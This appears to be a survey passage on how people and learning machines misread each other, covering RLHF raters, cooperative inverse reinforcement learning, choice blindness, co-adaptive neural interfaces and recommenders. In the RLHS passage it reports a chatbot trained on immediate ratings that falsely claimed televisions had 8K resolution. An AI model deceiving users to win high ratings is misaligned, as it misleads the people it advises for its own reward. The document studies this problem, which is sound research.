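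Right after the videos, participants had written down which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated the safety concerns in these answers, and its scores suggest that people who saw the crash thought less of the car. This supports the idea that the videos changed beliefs about the car, but a crash might also remind people that driving is dangerous, whoever is at the wheel.

### Telling the two mistakes apart

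The ratings in the experiment with Elfie are similarly ambiguous. A participant who expects her to slip might think that the ground is icy or that she is clumsy. The first explanation is more likely because the instructions mentioned only the ground. Outside an experiment, a user who moves a robot's route away from an edge gives no such clue, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

If a person teaching a robot is wrong about the ground it walks on, someone can tell her the facts, or she can see what happens to a robot that walks there. The designer can instead leave her belief alone and build a learner that allows for it, either by using a method such as bootstrapped return or by inferring her beliefs from her behaviour. This is possible because the ground has properties that the learner may know better than she does.

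Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, apply a remedy of this kind to chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice immediately is rating her own prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In the paper's simulations, training on immediate ratings made shoppers more satisfied while the actual benefit of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, such as whether the television met the shopper's needs, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Another language model played the shoppers during training, but training on these later ratings also did better in a study with real people.

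A user who is mistaken about the robot needs to know what it will be able to do, so telling her that the ground is firm won't help. Correcting her doesn't always mean making her more confident. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, or regularly showing them recordings of how the current learner behaves. They warn that the recordings must be representative, because hiding failures would be a way of steering people's preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead considers getting people to choose the way the learner's preference model assumes they do.

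Recordings of the learner can also go out of date. Training won't change how slippery the ground is, but it should improve the learner, so a rater needs to judge plans for the learner as it will be after training. If she watches an early version of a car weave across the road, she may teach caution that the finished car doesn't need. Newer recordings can correct her later choices, but her earlier comparisons stay in the training data unless somebody removes them or asks her again.

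## When the machine misreads how the user is teaching

A machine can misread a user even when she is right about both the world and the machine, because its designers also have to assume something about why she chose the signal she gave. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may repeat a step or take a detour to teach it something. A robot designed to expect efficient behaviour will treat the detour as a sign of what she likes. If the robot is instead designed to expect lessons, it will mistake her ordinary work for teaching.

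### A game with one payoff

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goal by looking for a reward function under which their behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two flaws in this method. First, a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself after watching someone make it. Designers can fix this by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task, and a good teacher would also show the robot where to find the spare coffee.

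Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a goal. Only the human sees the goal, though both players know how likely each goal was.
2. At each step both players act, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal.

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. Nobody has to add either to the game as a separate aim.

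In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot assumes that she simply makes whatever is worth most to her. If she makes two of a kind, it makes 90 of that kind, and if she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each. With θ = 0.49, her choices work out like this:

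| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Giving up 0.02 on her own turn gains her about 4 overall. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would have a reason to consider making one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Because the robot makes this assumption about her, she has a reason to violate it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect this from experienced users.

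They also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid while it learned which areas were valuable. An expert who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator visited other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions with three or ten features, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations. It did best when its setting for how reliably people choose the best route (the β of earlier sections) was moderate. At zero, the robot treats the person's movements as random and learns nothing. At a very high setting, many different reward functions predict the same route, so she cannot show it which one is hers.

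CIRL is more useful as an account of incentives than as a description of users. The best pair of strategies assumes that somebody can program both players in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible, though they suggest that the solution might help in training people to teach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that users are usually not very aware of all their preferences, whereas the human in CIRL observes her reward function. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger versions of the game solvable and did not require the human to be perfectly rational. The human still taught in these solutions, and the robot still interpreted her behaviour as teaching.

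### Reasoning about each other

In the office game, the robot loses nothing by misreading the human, because its response to each of her three choices would not change if it realised she was teaching. In other games, a robot that realises she chose a demonstration to teach it something can infer more from the demonstration, and she can then rely on the robot to do so.

Patrick Shafto and his colleagues study this back-and-forth as *cooperative inference*. In the form that Milli and Dragan use, it alternates between two equations:

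R_k(goal | demonstration) ∝ H_k(demonstration | goal)

H_k+1(demonstration | goal) ∝ R_k(goal | demonstration)

H stands for the human, R for the robot and k for the round of reasoning. The first equation is Bayes' rule for a robot that starts with even odds on every goal. In the second, the human favours a demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would point that robot towards her goal. The first two rounds define four characters:

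- The **literal human**, H₀, simply pursues the goal.
- The **literal robot**, R₀, interprets a demonstration as if it came from H₀.
- The **pedagogic human**, H₁, chooses demonstrations that will inform R₀.
- The **pedagogic robot**, R₁, interprets a demonstration as if it came from H₁.

Take the grass example from the first section, in which a literal human crosses the grass half the time when it is allowed and never when it is forbidden. Repeating the two equations gives these figures:

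| Round | Chance she keeps to the pavement when grass is allowed | Robot's belief that grass is allowed after she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 50% | 33% |
| 1 (pedagogic) | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% |

The same walk along the pavement is stronger evidence that grass is off limits when the robot assumes a better teacher, because a better teacher would be less likely to take that route if grass were allowed. In the simpler version of the example, the pedagogic human always crosses the grass when she may, so the robot's belief that grass is allowed falls to zero. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to CIRL, pairing a human who has an incentive to be informative with a robot that expects her to be.

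### Which mistake is safer

Designers rarely know whether a user is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan therefore ask whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to look for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. Writing U(H, R) for the payoff that a human and a robot share, they prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

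1. R₁ is the best possible response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with the literal robot, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is the best possible response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The robot and the human are mismatched when a literal robot learns from a pedagogic human, or a pedagogic robot learns from a literal human. The first pair does at least as well as the second on every task.

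We can put numbers on the ranking using the simple version of the grass example. Suppose grass is allowed half the time and the robot's score is the average squared error of its belief, so 0 is perfect.

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.25 |
| Literal robot | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The pedagogic robot makes its errors when a literal human happens to keep to the pavement although grass is allowed.

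The ranking implies that the literal robot has the better worst case. Which robot does better on average also depends on how many users teach and how much each mistake matters. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error when more than 60% of people are pedagogic. A designer who is confident that most users will teach, and teach as the model predicts, could reasonably choose the pedagogic robot.

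### When trying to teach makes things worse

The second line of Milli and Dragan's proof assumes that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the actual literal robot as she would by simply pursuing the goal, though she need not be rational or find the best demonstration. This assumption matters most for mental models because a user who is wrong about how the robot learns may not satisfy it.

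A hypothetical thermostat holds a room at 18 °C, and the user wants 20. She believes that the thermostat averages its old setting with the new one, so she sets 22, expecting it to settle on 20. In fact it adopts the latest setting, and the room ends up 2 degrees too warm. She was being pedagogic, choosing her signal for the effect she expected it to have on the learner, but she would have got the right temperature by simply setting 20.

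The second inequality now fails, and so does the conclusion that Milli and Dragan draw from it. To see why, compare the actual thermostat with one that suits her belief, which would have to do the averaging she imagines:

| | User sets 22 to allow for averaging | User simply sets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat adopts the latest setting | 2° too warm | Exact |
| Thermostat averages old and new | Exact | 1° too cold |

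The thermostat that takes settings literally now has the larger worst-case error, 2 degrees instead of 1. The theorem is still correct, because it does not cover a teacher whose efforts backfire. But whether a literal learner is safer depends on the user's model of the learner, and the designer cannot establish that by proof.

The people who taught a program about cartoon faces by changing one irrelevant feature at a time had a milder version of this problem. Their lessons helped the program, but less than they could have. A mistaken lesson can be merely inefficient or worse than no lesson at all, depending on the machine.

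### Sixty people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people for an earlier study. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned 2 cents per point.

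One group earned money only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as a bonus. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours, and some walked in loops over safe tiles, apparently to show that the tiles were safe.

Milli and Dragan then had two simulated robots, one literal and one pedagogic, guess which of the eight reward functions each participant had. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. Its lead was small enough to be chance, but in theory the pedagogic robot should have been ahead, as it was when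 Milli and Dragan simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. Only 70.0% of people in the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, while 89.7% of people outside that group fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

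They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from one move to the next. A half-and-half mixture fitted the teaching group best, but many individuals were close to one extreme or the other. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when every simulated person used the same even mixture, and 90% of the time when each had their own.

At 90%, however, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so something else about real teachers must have made it perform worse. Milli and Dragan do not know what. They consider these unknown differences a better reason to prefer the literal robot than the differences they could measure.

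The result is limited evidence on its own. The 60 participants were divided between two groups, so the 70.0% represents only about 20 people, and there were only eight goals to choose from. The participants also believed they were teaching another person, so the experiment did not directly test how they would have taught a robot. Their attempts to teach did help the literal robot, so the assumption that fails with the averaging thermostat held here, on average.

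### Better predictions, worse guesses

Milli and Dragan tried to repair the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, but this did not improve its guesses about the participants' goals. The mixture model they used predicted the participants' moves far better than either of the original models.

Their small example, with labels added, shows how this can happen. A person has goal A or goal B, each equally likely, and a robot sees her point left, wait or point right. The table shows nine observations and the probability of each kind under two models of her behaviour.

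| Goal and behaviour | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, points left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, waits | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B, waits | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, points right | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each model's score is the product of its probabilities for all nine observations. Model 1 scores four times as high as model 2, mainly because it predicts that people with goal B will point right, and they usually did.

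The robot can now use each model to infer the goals. Under both models, pointing left can only mean A and pointing right can only mean B, so the robot identifies the goal with certainty in those six cases. The models differ only on waiting. Under Model 1, waiting is equally likely with either goal, so the correct goal gets a probability of 1/2 each time, for a combined score of 1/8 (0.125) over the three cases. Under Model 2, someone who waits is twice as likely to have goal B as goal A, so the correct goal gets a probability of 1/3 once and 2/3 twice, for a combined score of 4/27 (about 0.148).

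Model 2 is therefore worse at predicting behaviour but better at inferring goals. It greatly misjudges how often people point right, but this doesn't affect the inference, since nobody with goal A would point right anyway. Inference depends on how the probability of the observed behaviour differs between goals, so a model can predict behaviour more accurately without inferring goals any better. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could instead fit a model of people to infer goals accurately, but the calculation is harder because it involves every possible goal at once. It also requires training examples in which someone already knows the person's true goal.

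### How large an error does a wrong assumption cause?

Some false assumptions about users are fairly harmless. Suppose a robot assumes β = 1 when a person chooses with β = 3. When one option is worth one point more than another, she picks it about 95% of the time. To explain this at β = 1, the robot has to infer a difference of three points. It exaggerates every difference threefold but still ranks the options correctly. This causes trouble only when the robot has to weigh her preference against something on a different scale, such as a repair bill or another person's wishes.

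In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out mathematically which errors the standard models tolerate. Under the usual model of noisy choice, a learner with the wrong β still ranks policies correctly, but one with the wrong discount factor or dynamics generally doesn't. The driver on ice and the people who planned routes for an elf are cases of wrong dynamics, since they acted on beliefs about the dynamics that a learner wouldn't attribute to them. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that even very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

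A tiny difference in behaviour can make a large difference to the inferred reward. With β = 1, someone who picks the worse of two options once in 1,000 times appears to value the better one about 6.9 points more. For someone who picks the worse option once in 100,000 times, the gap is 11.5 points. An observer would need thousands of choices to tell these two people apart, yet the inferred gaps differ by more than four points.

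Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan were less pessimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, whose simulations of mistaken demonstrators are described in the previous section. They, too, constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If those assumptions hold, improving the model is worthwhile even though it will never be perfect.

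These results help explain why the pedagogic robot is so easily misled. Its model gives uninformative behaviour a very low probability, so when a real person behaves that way, the robot's inference can be badly wrong. The literal model makes weaker predictions about what people will do, so its predictions are less likely to be wrong.

### People who know they are training something

In most of these models, a person either teaches or does not. Real users may switch from one to the other when told that a machine is learning from their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything.

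In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, some supposedly from other people and some from an AI. About half knew that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than people who had heard nothing about training, but the two groups did not differ on fair offers.

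Participants who rejected unfair offers while training an AI might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. To test this, a second experiment added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would encounter. This group rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, and about as often as people training an AI they would encounter themselves. Rejecting an offer cost participants little. They received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 could cost them at most 15 cents.

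*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five studies. People who had trained an AI came back to play again, knowing that nobody would use their answers for training. They kept rejecting unfair offers at the higher rate. Telling people that the training is over may therefore not show a designer how they behave when they aren't teaching.

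An AI that learned from these choices could misread them in more than one way. If it is meant to predict how people respond to offers when they aren't teaching, it will overestimate how often they reject unfair ones. If it is meant to propose splits that people consider fair, the extra rejections are what people wanted to teach it, and correcting for teaching would remove that lesson. The designer has to know whether people changed their choices in order to teach, and also what those choices are evidence of.

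It is also unclear how participants thought the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues did not tell them in the 2023 experiments, and they point out that the results depend on what people imagined. An AI trained to maximise its own winnings would use a rejection differently from one trained to copy people's idea of fairness. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, WashU, adds that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives in the 2024 studies. In the article, Wouter Kool suggests that people may not have been thinking about the consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out".

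A follow-up study makes deliberate strategy look less likely. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool changed the AI's role so that it would learn to respond to proposals that the participants or others would make later. Someone who wanted the most money should now accept low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers too. People rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they acted on intuition about fairness. If so, they are a poor fit for CIRL's pedagogic human, who works out how each choice affects the learner. They changed their behaviour because an AI was learning from them, but they may not have planned what it would learn.

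Users of recommenders, by contrast, often have a plan. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews studies of TikTok users who changed what they liked, whom they followed and which hashtags they used in order to shape their feeds. Some also wanted to affect other people's feeds, to counter what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups. A recommender that takes a like as a sign of enjoyment is a literal learner with a partly pedagogic user. *Folk theories*, or informal ideas of how the algorithm works, guide these users. Their efforts improve on ordinary use when the folk theory is right, and Milli and Dragan's ranking then applies. A user whose theory is wrong may be in the same position as the woman who set her thermostat to 22.

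### Choices people do not recognise as their own

Both the literal and the pedagogic model assume that the person has a definite preference and that her choice depends on it. *Choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another option, gives some reason to doubt this. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and most didn't notice when the researchers handed them the one they had rejected. Many then explained why they preferred it.

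Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped in the kind of comparison that companies use for RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and wrote reasons for ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page asking for reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

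The explanations for the swapped choices reveal more than the headline figure:

| What the explanation referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, people defended the answer they had turned down. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet. But in a third of cases, the reasons people gave still matched their original choice, which suggests that many partly remembered what they had preferred and didn't object.

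Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the way a company asks will shape what it learns. The experiment supports this only indirectly. In ordinary RLHF, the company records the first choice and nobody swaps it, so failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the recorded choice was wrong. Participants could no longer see both answers when they wrote their reasons, whereas raters in practice often can. Language models also did most of the classifying of the explanations. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of weak preferences.

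Wu then trained reward models on a large dataset of such comparisons with some of the labels swapped. The gap between a small model's scores for better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. Yet the small model's accuracy in picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%. Wu warns that the standard accuracy check would not reveal this damage.

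The usual preference formula predicts much of this for random swaps. If people prefer one answer 88% of the time, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is two points. Swapping a random 10% of labels makes the preference look like 80% and reduces the gap to about 1.4 points, while swapping 30% reduces it to about 0.6. Random swaps therefore act much like a wrong β, shrinking the differences between scores without reversing their order.

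Errors are more dangerous when they are concentrated in particular pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs that the original model had found hardest to separate, the signal almost disappeared, while swapping the clearest 30% left most of it intact. People's least stable choices might well fall on close pairs. Wu's evidence for this comes from language models acting as judges, which were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their first preference was weak. The human experiment did not establish the same pattern.

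## What happens when user and machine adapt to each other

In most of the examples so far, only one side learned. In everyday use, a person and a machine often adapt to each other at the same time, which engineers call *co-adaptation*. They can then fail even when either would have succeeded if only one of them were learning.

Suppose a person steers a cursor and the software adds a correction of its own, so that the cursor's position is the sum of what the two contribute. The cursor lands 4 cm from the target. Call this gap g. Before the next attempt, the person corrects a share a of the gap and the machine corrects a share b:

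next gap = g − ag − bg = g(1 − a − b)

| | Each corrects all of it | Each corrects half | Each corrects a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one round | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After three rounds | −4 | 0 | 0.5 |

When only the user or the machine adapts, it should correct the whole gap between them, which closes it in one step. If both correct the whole gap at the same time, they overshoot by the size of the original gap, and this repeats indefinitely. Suppose the user corrects a share a of the gap at each step and the machine corrects a share b. The gap shrinks only if a + b is between 0 and 2. Above 2 it grows, so shares of 1.25 each turn a gap of 4 into −6 and then 9.

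The person's best share is 1 − b, which she can't work out unless she knows how strongly the machine will respond. If she thinks the machine is fixed, she will correct the whole gap, see the cursor move 8 cm when she asked for 4, and perhaps conclude that it is twice as sensitive as she thought. This conclusion is false, but it helps by leading her to halve her next correction. If she keeps revising her estimate in the same way, she ends up correcting almost nothing, and the machine makes nearly all of the correction. The cursor reaches the target even though she badly misunderstands how.

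### A cursor driven by brain signals

Cursors like this exist in brain-computer interfaces, which translate recorded brain activity into commands for a device. The program that does the translating is the *decoder*. Neuroscientists say the user has an *internal model* of the decoder, meaning the brain's prediction of what its commands will do. This is a mental model in the sense used here, though the user may be unable to put any of it into words.

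In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) estimated the internal models of two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey moved a cursor to one of 16 targets using activity recorded in its motor cortex. The researchers calibrated the decoder at the start of the day and then kept it fixed. Both monkeys had success rates of nearly 100% and an average movement time of under a second.

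The researchers looked for a monkey's internal model by searching for the imaginary decoder under which its brain activity would have sent the cursor straight to the target. They tested this decoder on attempts they had not used to find it. The mismatch between the imaginary decoder and the real one explained about 65% of the cursor's errors, 70% for one monkey and 59% for the other. On some of the cursor's most roundabout paths, the brain activity was right for the decoder the monkey seemed to expect.

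The researchers checked two other explanations. Random noise in the brain signals did not produce the same pattern in a simulation, and the monkeys could move the real cursor in almost every direction. Some of the 65% comes from smoothing the signals over time. Without smoothing, the share was 54% and 46%. The method also assumes that a monkey always aims straight at the target, so it would count a deliberately curved path as a false belief.

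These internal models were wrong, but nothing suggests they were out of date. The decoder stayed the same throughout these trials, and the mismatch did not shrink with practice. In further trials with one monkey, the researchers abruptly changed the directions in which some of the neurons pushed the cursor. Errors rose sharply, and over the next few hundred trials the monkey's internal model moved towards the new decoder but never quite matched it. Golub and colleagues suggest that the original model had not improved because it was "good enough", producing too few errors to put much pressure on the monkey to change it.

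### When the decoder learns too

*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* explains that a fixed decoder eventually causes problems because both the equipment and the user's body change over months of use. Many designers therefore let the decoder keep adapting. In theory, adaptation can also improve performance in its own right. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) showed that, under mild assumptions, two learners can outperform one learner with a fixed decoder.

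Whether user and machine adapt to each other depends partly on speed. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues studied 14 people who used the electrical activity of their muscles to make a cursor follow a target (*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*). Madduri's 2024 thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, describes the same experiment in more detail. Each trial lasted five minutes. The decoder started from random settings and adapted either slowly or fast, because nobody knew in advance how quickly the users would learn.

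All 14 people changed how they used their muscles during the trials, and they tracked the target better in the second half of the session. They tracked less accurately and improved less within each trial with the fast decoder than with the slow one. Estimates of how they responded to the target also changed less with the fast decoder, perhaps because it changed before they could adapt to it.

Madduri analyses the interface as a game between two players, each trying to reduce the tracking error and its own effort. In a version simplified to one adjustable number per player, the cursor's movement depends on the two numbers multiplied together. Each player adjusts its number a little at a time in whichever direction lowers its cost, at a learning rate α. If effort doesn't matter to either of them, the gap near a solution changes in each round by this factor:

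1 − 2α(user) − 2α(decoder)

This is the cursor formula again, with a and b equal to twice the learning rates. If both players have a rate of 0.75, the factor is −2, so the gap doubles and changes sign every round.

Penalising effort at one particular strength stops the two players from interfering with each other, so each has its own factor, 1 − 2α. At a rate of α = 0.75, that factor is −0.5, and both players settle down. The penalty also determines how they divide the work, which the error alone cannot do because 2 × ½ gives the same output as 1 × 1. But the players now give up some accuracy to reduce effort, and at that strength the simplified players settle on half the output the task requires. In the experiment, which used its own settings, changing the decoder's penalty affected how much effort users made but not how well they tracked.

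The journal version of this work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 and soon drew a technical objection. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that the experiment measures how the user and decoder behave together but can't isolate how the user learns. The researchers estimated how each user responded by fitting a straight line between what happened on the screen and what her muscles did over a short period. The decoder influences what happens on the screen, so it can also influence the line.

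In an invented example, a user's effort is always the square of the error. If the decoder keeps errors near 1 cm, the line fitted to her effort against error has a slope of 1. If it allows errors of about 3 cm, her effort is about 9 and the slope is about 3. She appears to have tripled her response, though she still follows the same rule. A real change can also go undetected, since Waggoner proves that a user who changes and one who doesn't can produce identical estimates.

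The proof shows that such confusion is possible, not that it occurred. It weakens the claim that users learned less with the fast decoder, but not the finding that they tracked worse with it, which the researchers measured directly. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, which would show how users respond to changes that their behaviour did not cause.

### Whose goal the pair reaches

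Users and designers of neural interfaces want the same result. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studies machines whose objective differs from the user's. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's action, h, and the machine's action, m, which the participant could not see. The machine's objective was to minimise ½m² − hm + h², which for any given h is smallest when m = h.

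Sixty people took part, 20 in each of three experiments, and the machine learned in a different way in each experiment. In one, it adjusted its action little by little to improve its own outcome. When it adjusted very slowly, the pair ended up near a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its action alone. When it adjusted very fast, its action followed the person's almost immediately, so the person was in effect choosing both actions. People found the action that was best for them under those conditions and did better than with the slow machine.

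In another experiment, the machine estimated how people would respond to its actions and then chose the best rule for reacting to them. As people adapted to each new rule and the machine updated its estimate, the outcome shifted further in the person's favour. The remaining machine tried two slightly different rules at a time, compared its own results under each, and moved towards the better one. This led people to the outcome that best met the machine's objective and left them worse off, even though they were still choosing the best actions available given how the machine reacted.

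A machine can steer a person's behaviour even when that person makes no mistakes. For example, the rider of an electric bicycle might want a combined output of 10 but dislike effort, so she minimises (10 − h − m)² + h², where h is her effort and m is the motor's.

| | Her effort | Motor's effort | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor always gives 4 | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| Motor matches her effort | 4 | 4 | 20 |

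The motor contributes the same amount in both cases. She works harder when it matches her because the motor adds a unit of effort for each one she adds. A manufacturer that wanted its customers to exercise more could choose the matching rule without telling them, and they would have no error to notice.

Fast adaptation by the machine helped people in the bar game but hindered them in the muscle experiment. This is probably because a fast machine in the bar game effectively follows a simple rule, m = h, which a person can learn, while a fast decoder keeps changing what each muscle movement does.

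Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, turned the approach to the user's advantage. As in the shared-payoff game of the previous section, both sides wanted the same outcome and only the person knew what it was. In this case she had to keep a circle as small as possible. In the simplest version, the machine alternated between two kinds of 10-second trial:

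1. It held its own setting still and recorded where the person settled.
2. It made its setting move in step with hers, so that she was controlling both. The setting she left it at became its next estimate.

According to the theory, once the machine knows the person's own best position, its remaining error halves each round, as in the right-hand column of the first table. The results from 80 people closely matched this prediction. The method also worked for another 60 people in versions where the person, the machine or both had two settings to control.

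This machine never infers a reward function, so it avoids several of the false assumptions described earlier. It still depends on the assumption that people quickly find the best response to whatever it does. The participants could do this because the researchers had given them a goal and the circle changed size as they moved. Someone adjusting a thermostat has to wait for the room to warm up, and may turn the dial again before feeling the effect of the first change.

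### Speaking more clearly to a machine

People sometimes adapt to a machine in ways that would work better with a person. When a listener mishears them, they slow down, pause between words and pronounce everything more carefully. They do the same with computers, and researchers call this *hyperarticulation*.

In *Modeling hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution*, Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1996) studied how people exaggerate their speech when a machine mishears them, partly because researchers had linked such speech to higher error rates. They simulated a system that made recognition errors and recorded people immediately before and after each error, so that they could compare the same speaker saying the same words. A recogniser that has learned from ordinary speech may find exaggerated speech harder to match. The speaker's attempt to repair one error can then cause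 the next, which leads her to exaggerate even more.

How much people harmed recognition by changing the way they spoke seems to have depended on the recogniser. In *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections*, people believed they were correcting a dictation program by repeating parts of a sentence. They over-articulated during corrections, and also before anything had gone wrong. This had a fairly small effect on error rates, and one commercial product, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, did slightly better on the exaggerated speech. Repeating a word or phrase on its own caused more trouble, with substantial problems for a recogniser built with the HTK software toolkit but only slight ones for Dragon.

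These systems are too old to be good evidence about the recognisers in use in 2026. People probably still over-articulate, since they have a lifetime of practice with human listeners. Whether it still backfires will depend on how much careful, halting speech a recogniser has learned from. A recogniser that adapts to its owner's voice could also create a new version of the problem if it learned mostly from her corrections. It might get better at understanding her when she is annoyed and worse the rest of the time.

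### Choosing for tomorrow's feed

While speakers change their behaviour to be understood now, users of recommenders often change theirs to influence what they will see later, as the TikTok users in the previous section did. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) concluded from an experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* that such behaviour is common. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did it in everyday life. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many of them.

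That answer is a self-report and may exaggerate how often people do this, but even an occasional strategic choice can mislead a recommender that treats it as a simple expression of taste. Suppose a user would get 3 points of enjoyment from a video about restoring old tractors. She expects that watching it will bring her 10 more such videos, each replacing one she would have enjoyed half a point more. Watching is worth 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2 points to her, so she skips the video, and the recommender records that she doesn't care for tractors.

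If the company changed the algorithm so that one view brought only four more tractor videos, and she knew it, watching would be worth 3 − 2 = 1 and she would watch. Her taste is the same in both cases, but the company records a view in only one of them. A company that tests a new algorithm on old records therefore can't assume people would behave as they did before, because those records partly reflect how users adapted to the old algorithm.

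A user could avoid this guesswork if she had a reliable button for saying what she wants. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested YouTube's buttons for the Mozilla Foundation with 22,722 volunteers and data on about 568 million videos. Engadget reported how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
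|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
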